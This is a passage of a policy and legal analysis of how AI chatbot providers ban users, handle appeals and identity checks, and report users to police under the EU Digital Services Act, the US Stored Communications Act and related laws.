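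The companies accept that the Act covers part of what they do. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes ChatGPT, its search function, a catalogue of user-made chatbots, a developer forum and the Sora video generator, and says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accepts that "some aspects" of the Claude website fall under the Act but doesn't list them. A European user who loses a whole account over a private conversation therefore can't easily tell whether they have a right to complain or are relying on the company's goodwill.

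On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which brings it under the Act's strictest rules from January 2027. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function are only part of its audience, and that the status of the chat function is still undecided. Under the Act's text, as published by the Council of the EU, the largest services must assess risks to fundamental rights such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination, consider how enforcing their own terms affects those risks, and pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor could therefore ask how often OpenAI bans people by mistake, but this would not restore anyone's account. A search engine, as such, is also not required to give users the reasons for a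 suspension, as hosting services are under Article 17.

Article 21 lets users of online platforms take a dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, mainly hears social media cases. It received 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, more than 12,000 of them within its scope, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*. Suspensions are especially hard to review. Appeals Centre Europe complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the "vast majority" of suspension cases, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to hand over the content it needs.

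A chatbot user might do better, because they can supply the conversation themselves if they still have a copy. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, but it may restrict what they can export depending on the violation, so the export could leave out the disputed conversation.

### What the ban and appeal figures show

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals every six months. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as Anthropic reported for the previous six months. The earliest figures below come from Anthropic (2025), and the percentages are calculated from the totals.

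| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

About one appeal in ten against Anthropic's bans succeeded in the first half of 2026, but this does not establish how many bans were mistakes. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or 0.37% of the total, which is roughly the lowest the error rate could be if every reversal was correct. If Anthropic wrongly banned people who did not appeal as often as it wrongly banned those who did, the number of mistakes would be about 1.2 million.

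Neither figure is a good estimate of how often bans are wrong. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and a fraudster who registered thousands of fake accounts won't appeal every ban. Both facts suggest that bans nobody appealed were more often correct than those that were appealed. But a casual user banned by mistake may switch to a rival chatbot instead of appealing. Anthropic also judges the appeals itself, so the statistics miss errors that result from a badly written rule or that a second reviewer repeats. A better measure would need an independent reviewer to re-examine a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed, with access to the conversations. If 5% of a sample of 1,000 bans were wrong, the true rate would probably be within about 1.4 percentage points of that.

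The jump in 2026 is hard to interpret and doesn't show that dangerous use grew eightfold, because Anthropic does not break the bans down by reason. It might have caught a large wave of fake accounts, or enforced its country restrictions more strictly. Reversals rose about 25-fold, much faster than bans, so perhaps a new detector was cruder than the old one or reviewers became more generous. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for the first half of that year and described enforcement only of its usage policy. Later reports add its terms of service and country restrictions, but that change came before the jump, so it doesn't explain it.

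OpenAI's main transparency page gives no total for bans or appeals. The company files separate data for the EU, but it counts warnings as suspensions of service, according to its cover letter. It also counts each action separately when it takes several over one piece of content. The number of suspensions it reports is therefore higher than the number of people who lost access.

Providers have admitted to disabling some accounts by mistake. In the forum thread *Account Deactivated*, where a customer had complained of a rejected appeal, OpenAI's support staff confirmed that a known fault had wrongly deactivated some accounts. In November 2026, Google disabled the account of a developer called Noah while he was completing an identity check for its coding tool, Antigravity. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reported that Google called this "a mistake on our part", blamed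 systems meant to catch hijacked accounts, and said that it had nothing to do with AI use. Noah got his account back within a day, after millions of people had seen his post about it and a Google DeepMind employee had publicly promised to fix the problem.

### What a ban achieves

A ban immediately ends the provider's help. The user also loses their saved conversations and has to set up somewhere else, which takes time and perhaps money. That matters most to people who do harm as a business. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts posing as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia, partly by typing prompts and partly through an automated chatbot. Such a group needs cheap, steady access to a model, so each ban interrupts its work and raises its costs, even if the group later returns.

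Someone planning a single attack needs far less access. By the time they are banned, they may already have the answers they wanted, and they could get the rest from a few more conversations elsewhere. If they become more determined soon after the ban, the provider that knew their history won't see it, as the Tumbler Ridge case showed.

A banned user can return under another identity or buy access from a reseller. Okta, which sells login and identity software and so has an interest in the problem, found more than half a dozen services advertising resold access to AI models in underground forums and messaging apps. Typical discounts are 70% to 90%. Two of the resellers accidentally exposed their customer counts, which were both under a thousand. Many customers of such services want a lower price or live where the provider does not operate, so buying resold access does not prove bad intent.

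When someone resells access, the provider can't see who is typing, much as it can't see who is using a business's own app. If the provider closes the reseller's account, harmless customers may lose access while a dangerous one follows the reseller to a new account. Customers also take a risk, because the reseller can read everything they send.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without an account. No company can then disable their access or review their conversations. A banned user can switch to such a model, but how much this weakens the ban depends on what they want to do. A less capable model may be enough for rehearsing a grievance or drafting scam messages, whereas an advanced cyberattack might require the best model available.

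A ban is therefore most useful where the provider's product gives an offender something they can't easily replace. Where it doesn't, the provider also has to weigh the information it would lose by closing the account. It could stop the model from helping with a dangerous subject but leave the account open for a short time under human review. This would seriously intrude on an innocent user, such as a novelist, and it makes sense only if the reviewer can act on what they learn.

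### Identity checks and graded access

By late 2026 the main providers had started verifying some users' identities. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* tells users to expect a check when they access certain capabilities, or as part of routine security and compliance work. They must show an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying for an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number.

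A contractor called Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic sets the rules for their use and can view the records, for example when it reviews an appeal. It promises not to train its models on them, but it will disclose them in response to valid legal demands. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the system uses the selfie to build a template of the user's facial geometry, which it matches against the document. Unlike a password, facial geometry can't be changed after a leak. The article also notes that the venture capital firm Founders Fund has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

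The checks exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic refuses digital IDs, photocopies, student cards and temporary paper documents, so someone with an expired passport or a refugee with only temporary papers may be unable to pass. Others will decline to give a contractor an image of their face, particularly if they use the chatbot for something private. Anthropic asks only some users for ID, so some people without documents can still use the service, but users can't know in advance whether they will be asked.

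Both companies also tie their models' most sensitive abilities to verification. Cybersecurity is the obvious case, because finding a weakness to repair it looks much like finding one to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, while OpenAI opened its cyber tools to a wider group of verified users, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

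OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two levels above ordinary access. OpenAI says users approved for Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals from some models when they ask for defensive security work. Daybreak Red extends this to the newest models and specialised ones, and only organisations can apply for it. To get Blue, an individual must be at least 18, live in an eligible region, pay for a suitable plan, pass any identity check, and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI tells rejected applicants that its support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

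Anthropic has a comparable programme with three levels. Business customers on its API or enterprise plans can apply for any level, while subscribers to its personal and team plans are eligible only for one, Defense Access. An earlier version, the Cyber Use Case, excluded organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep no record of their prompts. The exclusion is understandable, since a provider can't investigate misuse it has no record of, but it made customers give up some privacy to get more capability.

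Graded access has an advantage over a ban because the provider can withdraw one risky ability and leave the rest. A Daybreak user who loses approval keeps their ChatGPT account and existing chats. This matters when the provider makes a mistake. A fault in OpenAI's own verification process led it to remove access from some Blue users, who kept their ordinary accounts. OpenAI apologised and told them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would get their access back.

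Verification can also make a ban harder to evade, because a banned user with a new email address still has the same passport. This helps only where the provider requires verification, and someone using the ordinary chatbot may never be asked for it. Verification also makes a mistaken ban more serious, because a person banned under their legal identity, rather than under one email address, may have no way back except an appeal. The more firmly a provider ties bans to people, the better its appeals process needs to be, especially if it also shares what it knows through a blocklist.

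### What fair treatment could involve

Due process offers a workable list of what a suspended user might reasonably ask for, starting with notice and reasons, although lawyers use the term mainly for the state's treatment of the accused. The standard objection is that explanations teach offenders how to avoid detection and warn suspects that someone is watching. This objection has some force, but it is stronger against some requests than others.

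Telling a user that their account has closed reveals almost nothing, because they will find out the next time they try to log in. But with a week's warning, a fraudster can move the operation elsewhere, and someone planning violence can finish asking questions. Article 17 sensibly requires the statement only by the day of the closure. A provider could delay notice further if police asked it to leave an account open during an investigation, but it would need to record the request and set an end date to keep such delays from becoming routine.

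Giving reasons is harder, because they can help people evade detection. But a user already knows what they wrote, so citing the rule and the conversation reveals much less than describing the detector that caught it. "We closed your account because of messages on 3 May about injuring a co-worker" lets a novelist answer the charge without disclosing how many such messages trigger a review. The objection is strongest against organised groups with many accounts, because they can compare which messages brought a ban and which did not. When a provider has good evidence that accounts were registered in bulk, naming a general category of violation should be enough until a real person appeals.

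In some intermediate cases, even disclosing the category would reveal sensitive information. EU data-protection law offers a way to handle some of them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 ruling on automated credit checks, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. An outside reviewer of account bans could work the same way, reading the secret evidence without passing it on.

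Having a person decide on bans gives offenders no information, so the objection here is the staff time it takes. Spending five minutes on each of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans would have taken 950,000 hours, the work of about 950 full-time reviewers for the half-year. Much of that time might have gone to fake accounts. Spending half an hour on each of the 398,000 appeals would have needed about 200 people. A provider could reasonably let software close accounts in bulk, provided that a person decides every appeal and reviews any ban for planned violence before it becomes permanent. But most users banned in error will never appeal, so a provider that relies on appeals alone won't correct those mistakes.

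Appeals carry a small risk that offenders will use them to test the system. Limits on repeat appeals can deal with that, and OpenAI already threatens action against people who misuse its complaints process. The greater weakness is in how the company handles appeals. ConductAtlas notes that OpenAI's policy gives users no timetable for an appeal and no standard for judging it. OpenAI does ask appellants for context about how they used the service, but an appeal is worth little if the company gives no reasons for the suspension, because users who don't know what they are accused of can only guess which context would help.

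In most cases short of an emergency, a provider should impose temporary limits before permanent ones. Google said in a public statement, reported by Sharma, that people who misuse its Gemini chatbot or Antigravity normally get a warning first and then lose only that service. A warned user may learn to phrase requests more carefully. But many people who test a chatbot's limits will stop once warned, and the provider can still see what the others do next. If a reviewer sees signs of imminent violence, the provider should cut off the dangerous help immediately, without a warning. It can still make the suspension provisional and have a second person review it within a day or two.

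### When the user depends on the service

A mistaken ban may only briefly inconvenience a casual user, who loses their chat history and possibly some money, then signs up with a competitor. A short explanation, a refund, a copy of their data and a working appeal would cover most of what they need.

A developer whose product runs on a provider's model can lose a business the same afternoon the provider suspends the account. In *Account Deactivated in Error* (Balakhonov), a British developer tells OpenAI's user forum that he lost his account while his applications relied on the API. The staff member who answered expressed sympathy and sent him to the same appeal form as everyone else. This is a single unverified report. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) relays other unverified reports from people who lost shared team accounts and $200-a-month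 subscriptions on November 7.

Shared accounts also let one person's conduct affect others. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on the level of violations across their whole account, so a company may be held responsible for what its own users type. Anthropic can also put an entire organisation on hold for unusual activity while individual members remain in good standing, and those members can click a button to request a review. An employee whose work depends on the tool may not know what a colleague did, and so can say little in the organisation's defence.

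A Google ban can extend beyond AI, and the user may lose their email, photos and the means of resetting passwords for other services. Another developer, Ed Andersen, said that a payment for fried chicken led Google to freeze his payments account, which stopped his advertising income and then his YouTube earnings. He argued that Google should block only the service with the problem. After the two complaints spread, several developers said they would not use Gemini with their main accounts.

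Businesses in some other markets have firmer protection. Under British rules derived from EU law, an online marketplace must give a seller at least 30 days' notice, with reasons, before ending its service altogether, subject to exceptions. Britain has also strengthened the requirements for payment firms to give customers notice and reasons when closing their accounts. The marketplace rule probably doesn't protect a company that only buys access to a model, because the company isn't selling through a marketplace.

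The same notice period would be dangerous for an AI account that someone was using to commit fraud. But if a provider suspects one of a business's customers, it could ask the business to block that person and restrict the risky capability while the provider investigates. The provider would need a reason to believe the business was honest, and verified company details would help. A reseller can pose as a small software firm with many customers, so a provider can't promise every business a grace period. It could still offer a named contact, and a decision within hours once the business has shown who it is and what would stop working if its account were suspended.

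## When may a provider report a user to the police?

An American provider may report a user to the police on its own initiative if it honestly believes that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The law is less clear about reporting crimes that threaten only money or property, because the answer depends on whether a 1986 privacy statute covers chatbots. Within these limits, each company sets its own threshold, and none of the largest companies publishes enough detail for users to know what would lead to a report.

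### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act to protect messages that technology companies hold for their users. Section 2702 of Title 18, which FindLaw reproduces, covers voluntary disclosures. It generally bars companies from revealing the contents of customers' communications to anyone. The bar applies to companies that offer the public an "electronic communication service", such as email, or a "remote computing service", which stores or processes customers' data. These companies also may not give a government agency records about a customer, such as a name or email address.

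The emergency exception in section 2702(b) lets a provider disclose the contents of a conversation to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith, even mistakenly, that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the emergency "requires disclosure without delay". The provider may share only communications "relating to the emergency", so a reviewer alarmed by one conversation should not send the police everything the user has ever written. Section 2702(c) contains a matching exception for account records, which the police need to find the person.

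The danger can be to "any person", including the user, so a provider may report a user who is about to kill themselves. A company that chooses not to is following its own policy.

The emergency exception doesn't cover a user who is writing scam messages, because the victims risk losing money rather than their lives. The other exceptions fit that case poorly. A provider may give the police contents that it obtained "inadvertently" and that appear to concern a crime, but a company that runs software to look for crimes can hardly claim to have found them inadvertently. A provider may also disclose contents to protect its own rights or property, which fits a user who pays with stolen cards better than one who defrauds strangers. Finally, it may disclose contents if the user consents. Providers could argue that users consent by accepting terms that mention reports to the police, but a court may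 doubt that someone who clicked through the terms agreed to that.

Users can sue a provider that knowingly breaks these rules. But section 2707 gives the provider a complete defence, even against claims under other laws, if it relied in good faith on a permission in the statute. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against Verizon, which had given a customer's phone records to a police officer who said there was an emergency. A provider that reports a novelist by honest mistake is therefore reasonably safe from an American lawsuit.

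### Whether the Act covers chatbots

Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act in 1986 with email and rented computers in mind. A chatbot differs from email because the user writes to the provider's own software rather than to another person. The Act also protects messages held by a communication service only while they are in "electronic storage", which means temporary storage on the way to the recipient or a backup copy, and a saved chat history is arguably neither.

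A chatbot looks more like a remote computing service, because it processes text that the customer sends and returns a result. But the bar on disclosure covers such a service only if it holds the contents of customers' communications "solely" to provide storage or processing, and is not authorised to access them to provide any other service. Consumer terms often let the provider train its models on conversations, which may take those conversations outside the Act. Enterprise terms usually don't allow such training. A court could therefore conclude that the Act protects conversations under enterprise terms but not those under consumer terms, even when the model is the same.

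A provider might also argue that it is the "intended recipient" of whatever people type to its chatbot. The Act lets an intended recipient consent to disclosure, so if courts accepted this argument, the Act's bar on disclosure would have almost no effect on chatbots.

No court has settled whether the Act applies, and Judge Corley's finding against OpenAI in December 2026 left the question open. If courts hold that it doesn't, providers would be much freer under federal law to report suspected fraud and threats to property, subject to state law and their own privacy promises. They would also lose the Act's good-faith defence if a user sued them for breaking those promises. The police would no longer need a warrant under the Act to demand a conversation. The Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, may still require one, and EFF, an American digital-rights group,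 argues that it does.

The question also bears on British Columbia's complaint that OpenAI refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history. "We should all be asking them why," the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said when she announced the lawsuit, as Weichel reported. OpenAI's statement in reply did not explain the refusal. One possible reason is that the shooter was dead and the emergency over by then, and the Act has no exception for a government collecting evidence for a civil suit. This reason holds only if the Act covers ChatGPT, a claim Judge Corley did not accept. The refusal does not show that OpenAI hid evidence from detectives, since O'Leary wrote that the company gave the second account to the police as soon as it found it.

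### Referrals and police requests

A provider makes a referral on its own initiative, whereas it responds to a warrant or an emergency request from the police. OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests requires American agencies to produce a subpoena or court order for account information and a warrant for conversations. In an emergency, an officer may request records without any of these documents, but must describe the danger, specify the records and the period they cover, and explain why there is no time to go to a judge. OpenAI tells users about a government demand before complying, unless notice would be illegal or dangerous.

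A provider that reports a user to the police chooses the case, the evidence and the recipient. No judge needs to approve the report, because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government and not a private company acting on its own initiative.

Police usually get chat logs without a referral from the provider. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026), a Washington Post review, found 12 court cases over two years that cited chat logs. Michael Price, a lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told the Post that in criminal cases the person has often let officers look through their phone. A referral, by contrast, can lead police to someone they had no reason to investigate.

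In May 2026, for example, the FBI told police in Palm Beach County, Florida, about a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI had reported. According to a police affidavit, he had repeatedly told the chatbot since March that he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend, and had described waiting by her car to shoot her after volleyball practice. Officers identified the woman and learned that he had been sending her anonymous texts. He pleaded guilty in August to stalking and making electronic threats, and received eight years of probation. This is about as strong a case for referrals as there is, because the victim was real, the plan was specific, and evidence outside the chat confirmed the danger. Even so, the case took up to two months to reach local police, and OpenAI has not disclosed how long detection and review each took.

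### OpenAI's changing threshold

OpenAI has loosened its threshold for reporting users to the police since June 2025, when it decided not to report Van Rootselaar. That August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said the company "may" go to the police if reviewers found an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI did not refer users at risk of harming themselves, citing the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations.

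On February 26, 2026, O'Leary wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the criteria had since become more flexible. She said a user "may not discuss the target, means, and timing" of an attack and still pose a risk of imminent violence. She also said that under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June 2025.

She said the work with outside experts on the criteria began "several months" earlier, so the change may have come before the attack. If it did, OpenAI could have checked recently banned accounts against the new criteria, and it says it would have reported Van Rootselaar under them. Solomon seems to have recognized this. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that in March he asked Sam Altman to have every message flagged in the past year reassessed for referral to the RCMP. Such a review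 is difficult to square with the American emergency exception, because it is hard to argue that a ten-month-old message requires disclosure "without delay" unless something newer makes it urgent.

OpenAI published a public version of the new threshold in April 2026. It now says "we notify law enforcement" when a conversation shows "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user never explicitly discusses the target, means or timing. This is firmer than the August wording, since "may refer" has become "notify", but it is also vaguer. A reviewer who knows neither the target nor the date has little basis for calling an attack imminent, and must rely more on judging what kind of person would write such things. The change should catch more people who hide their plans, but it should also lead to more police visits to people who never had any.

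Reports made under the flexible test probably fall within the emergency exception, which depends on what the provider honestly believes. The exception would not cover a report that a reviewer made just to be safe, without believing there was an emergency.

### What six companies tell their users

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) offers the fullest comparison of referral policies. It starts from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. On this view, a company needs separate justifications for scanning a conversation for abuse and for passing it to the police, and the police need another to use it for a prosecution.

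Cheon and colleagues set out eight criteria, drawing mainly on the American rules for when doctors, therapists and technology companies may break confidentiality:

1. The harm is serious and threatens life or physical safety.
2. It is imminent.
3. The person, place or group at risk is identifiable.
4. A human decides, on the basis of facts in the conversation, and the company has published the factors that count.
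5. The recipient suits the risk, so that cases of self-harm go to crisis services.
6. The company sends only the information needed.
7. The state separately controls any use of the conversation to punish the user for what it contains.
8. Users know the criteria beforehand and learn of a referral once the danger has passed.

Some of these criteria are not absolute. A user who describes buying a gun for an attack but has set no date or place fails the second and third. Cheon and colleagues would still allow a report if a person confirmed both the intent and a realistic ability to carry out the attack.

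The study used 27 public documents from six American companies, collected in October 2026. Three evaluators, each a co-author of the study, judged each company on eight points. They left out the seventh criterion, which only the state can meet, and split the eighth into notice before and notice after a referral. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgments, and the majority decided the other seven.

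| Company | Risks that may lead to a report | Does a human decide? | Limit on information sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Yes | No limit given |
| Microsoft | Emergencies threatening life; crimes against Microsoft, its staff or customers | No mention | "Limited information" |
| Meta | Emergencies, fraud, threats to property and others | No clear statement | No limit given |
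| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or to property | No mention | No limit given |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | No clear statement | No limit given |
| xAI | Threats to rights, property or personal safety | No clear statement | No limit given |

No company published the specific facts that decide a referral. OpenAI came closest, but its "imminent and credible" standard describes a degree of risk without specifying what evidence would show it. No company required an identifiable target. Five of the six promise, with exceptions, to tell users when a government demands their data, but none makes that promise about reports it initiates itself. A user may therefore learn less about a referral than about a warrant, even though a judge has checked the warrant.

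The documents also conflict. OpenAI's April notice suggests that it reports only planned violence. Its privacy policy, updated in September 2026, also allows it to share conversations with governments to protect its rights and property, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that a user broke its terms. OpenAI does not say which document prevails. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to property, which is wider than the American emergency exception. If the Stored Communications Act covers Claude, Anthropic would need another exception, such as the user's consent, for disclosures to prevent harm to property.

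OpenAI's result depends heavily on how Cheon and colleagues handled these conflicts. At first, all three evaluators took the broad privacy policy to define the scope the company had reserved for itself. They then adopted a principle that gives precedence to documents specifically about referral, and rejudged seven of the 48 points. OpenAI counts as limiting referrals to imminent violence only under that principle; if the general policies prevail, no company does. The findings on deciding facts, targets and later notice hold either way.

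The three evaluators had helped write the study and followed the same guidelines, so, as they acknowledge, their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently but not that the guidelines are sound. When assessing how much information each company sends, all three agreed on only three of the six companies. The material was also uneven, since they found no law-enforcement policy for xAI and did not review the version of its Grok chatbot inside the social network X. A company may also behave better or worse than its documents suggest. For example, Anthropic's policies do not promise that a human decides on referrals, but a human did in the one Anthropic case that has become public.

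### The Florida arrest

According to an arrest report, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude on September 26, 2026, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a review team read them and alerted law enforcement. Deputies detained her at home without incident. The sheriff told a local broadcaster that she later said she used AI like a "diary", according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026).

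Prosecutors charged her on September 30 under section 836.10 of Florida's statutes, which covers written threats to carry out a mass shooting. The maximum sentence is 15 years, according to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, where defendants enter a plea, for November 2. No plea or verdict had become public by early December.

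It is legally unclear whether she threatened anyone. As TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) explains, the statute requires the sender to transmit the threat in a way that lets another person view it. Prosecutors can point out that Anthropic's reviewers could view it and did. But if a company's ability to open a file is enough, a private note kept in online storage would also meet the requirement. An earlier version of the statute covered only threats sent to the victim or the victim's family. Florida widened it in 2018 after a court threw out a case over tweets about a school shooting, which suggests that lawmakers had public posts in mind.

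The First Amendment raises another obstacle. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a state can punish a threat only if the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. Someone who thought only a machine would read her words may not have consciously disregarded that risk. Prosecutors could argue that Anthropic's terms warned her that it might report what she typed. The Palm Beach case offers little guidance because that user had also texted his victim, and he pleaded guilty, so the question was not tested in court.

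Anthropic may still have been right to report her. Her messages included a specific target and a claim about a new gun, which would satisfy most versions of the test. A provider trying to prevent a shooting does not need to show that the messages were themselves a crime. The police could also have responded without a prosecution, since Florida courts can issue a risk protection order, which temporarily takes guns away from someone who poses a serious danger. But once a provider hands over a conversation, it cannot control whether the police use it to prevent violence or to punish the person for writing it.

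### Reporting across borders

The American statute defines a "governmental entity" as an agency of the United States, a state or a local government. Read literally, its emergency exception for contents therefore doesn't allow a provider to send a conversation directly to foreign police. The provider may give them account records, because the bar on sharing those records applies only to the same American agencies. If the statute covers ChatGPT, OpenAI could have told the RCMP who Van Rootselaar was, but it would have needed another exception, or an American agency as a go-between, to tell them what she had written.

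This may explain why OpenAI has worked through the FBI even for a user in another country. In 2026 it told the FBI about a man in Brazil who had asked ChatGPT about hiring a hit man to kill both him and his eight-year-old son. Waldvogel and De Vynck cite a BBC report that the FBI informed the Brazilian authorities, who arrested him. Going through a second police force takes time, and someone at each stage has to decide whether the case is worth passing on. The direct contacts OpenAI has promised to set up with Canadian police would remove a step. OpenAI has not explained whether it thinks the Act does not apply or whether it would send the conversations themselves by another route.

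Canadian privacy law gives providers fairly wide permission to report users. The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act lets a company report someone on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime, including one that is about to happen. It also permits disclosure in an emergency that threatens anyone's life, health or security, but the company must then tell the user promptly in writing. None of the six companies promises such notice in its policies. A provider could avoid having to give notice by relying on the provision about crimes, if its evidence is good enough.

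The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for passing on personal data. Under its preamble, reporting possible crimes to a competent authority can be a company's legitimate interest, but the company must still limit the data to what is necessary. Conversations about violence often reveal information about a person's mental health, and the regulation protects such information more strictly. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, so a report sent through the FBI would also have to satisfy EU rules on sending data abroad.

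A provider then has to decide which police force to call. For *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, heise online asked OpenAI in 2025 whether it would contact the police where the user lived or those near its own headquarters. The article pointed out that the first would require knowing the user's location. An internet address usually reveals the country, unless the user hides it, but may not identify the right town. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act has a rule for choosing the country, and American law has no equivalent. Where Article 18 applies, the provider reports to police in the countries where the suspect or victim is, or where the crime may take place. If it cannot identify such a country, it may go to either the police in the country of its European base or Europol.

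Sometimes a provider knows which police force to contact, but a report would endanger the user. A user might threaten an official in a country where the police torture suspects, and a report could protect the official while exposing the user to torture. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI considers international human rights norms before handing over data. Its published criteria for referring users to the police contain no such safeguard, and Cheon and colleagues found no company whose criteria varied with the user's country. In findings printed with the Stored Communications Act in the US Government Publishing Office's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, Congress recognised that American and foreign law can impose conflicting obligations on providers. It favoured international agreements as the solution, but the exception it added to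 the Act covers orders from foreign governments, not reports that companies make on their own initiative.

### How often providers report users

None of the six companies appears to publish how many users it reports to the police for planning violence. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to give Waldvogel and De Vynck the company's figure.

The published figures on government requests do not include referrals, in which a provider reports a user to the police. OpenAI reported one emergency request in the second half of 2024, and its *Trust & transparency* lists 28 in the first half of 2026. Requests for the contents of conversations rose from 13 to 146 between the same periods. These numbers show that the police increasingly think of asking OpenAI for chats.

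Section 2702(d) requires the US attorney general to tell Congress each year how many accounts had their contents voluntarily disclosed to the Justice Department in emergencies. The report must also summarise the reasons for disclosure in investigations that closed without charges, where many false positives would appear. It includes disclosures to the FBI, which is part of the department, but not those made directly to a local sheriff. If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, the report need not include disclosures by their providers either.

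For now, outsiders learn about referrals mainly when they end in an arrest or a public dispute. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, a study of how chatbot conversations reach outsiders, Christakis (2026) cites an armed police call-out in Strasbourg as one of the few known cases and concludes that companies' criteria, volumes and error rates are almost entirely hidden. The known cases are a poor guide to the rest because someone the police visit and find harmless has little reason to tell a newspaper, and may never learn that a chatbot company prompted the visit.

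## What would happen if reporting to the police became compulsory?

If the law required AI providers to report dangerous users, police would almost certainly hear about more people who mean to do harm, but also about many more who don't. How many depends mainly on what triggers the duty and how the law punishes a missed report. American companies have had to report child sexual abuse material for more than 25 years, and their record suggests that a duty reliably produces reports but not necessarily useful ones.

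Twenty-one American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on December 3, 2026, about chatbots and gun violence. They asked the companies to have people review high-risk conversations involving firearms and to refer serious threats to police or mental-health crisis teams, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). Companies can decline such requests, and supporters of compulsory reporting want to remove that choice.

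### The arguments and the replies

Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, thinks police rather than company employees should judge whether a threat is credible. In a New York Times article that The Star reprinted, he calls for a law like the one that requires banks to file suspicious activity reports. Police can combine a company's report with information the company can't see. In Tumbler Ridge, a report would have gone to officers who already had some reason to worry.

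Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). She says police lack the capacity, and that the reports would include a lot of behaviour that isn't a problem. Van Dort, in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a post for a University of Minnesota law journal, proposes a tipline between companies and police. Providers would send it whatever their algorithms flagged as a serious threat, and independent experts would decide what to pass on. She concedes that some cases would still be difficult, and that a police visit can startle people and escalate.

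If police are to make the decision, as Marple wants, the law would have to specify what a report must contain as well as when a company must file one, because officers can judge only what they receive. Anthropic reported one user over an apparent threat to kill its staff but didn't give police transcripts of the chats, according to Common Dreams. Police did not arrest the user, who later said the talk of buying a gun wasn't serious.

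Companies also have the motive for silence that Marple described, since a chat may embarrass them. He recalls that when he worked at OpenAI, the investigations team mainly told police about child exploitation material, which federal law required it to report. But Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, says in remarks relayed by Common Dreams that AI companies face "significant liability" if they stay silent and a crime follows, which pushes them to disclose too much. Tumbler Ridge probably shifted the balance toward disclosure. OpenAI suffered no consequences for staying silent in June 2025, but it now faces 41 lawsuits. Compulsory reporting might therefore change OpenAI's behaviour less than that of a smaller company nobody has sued.

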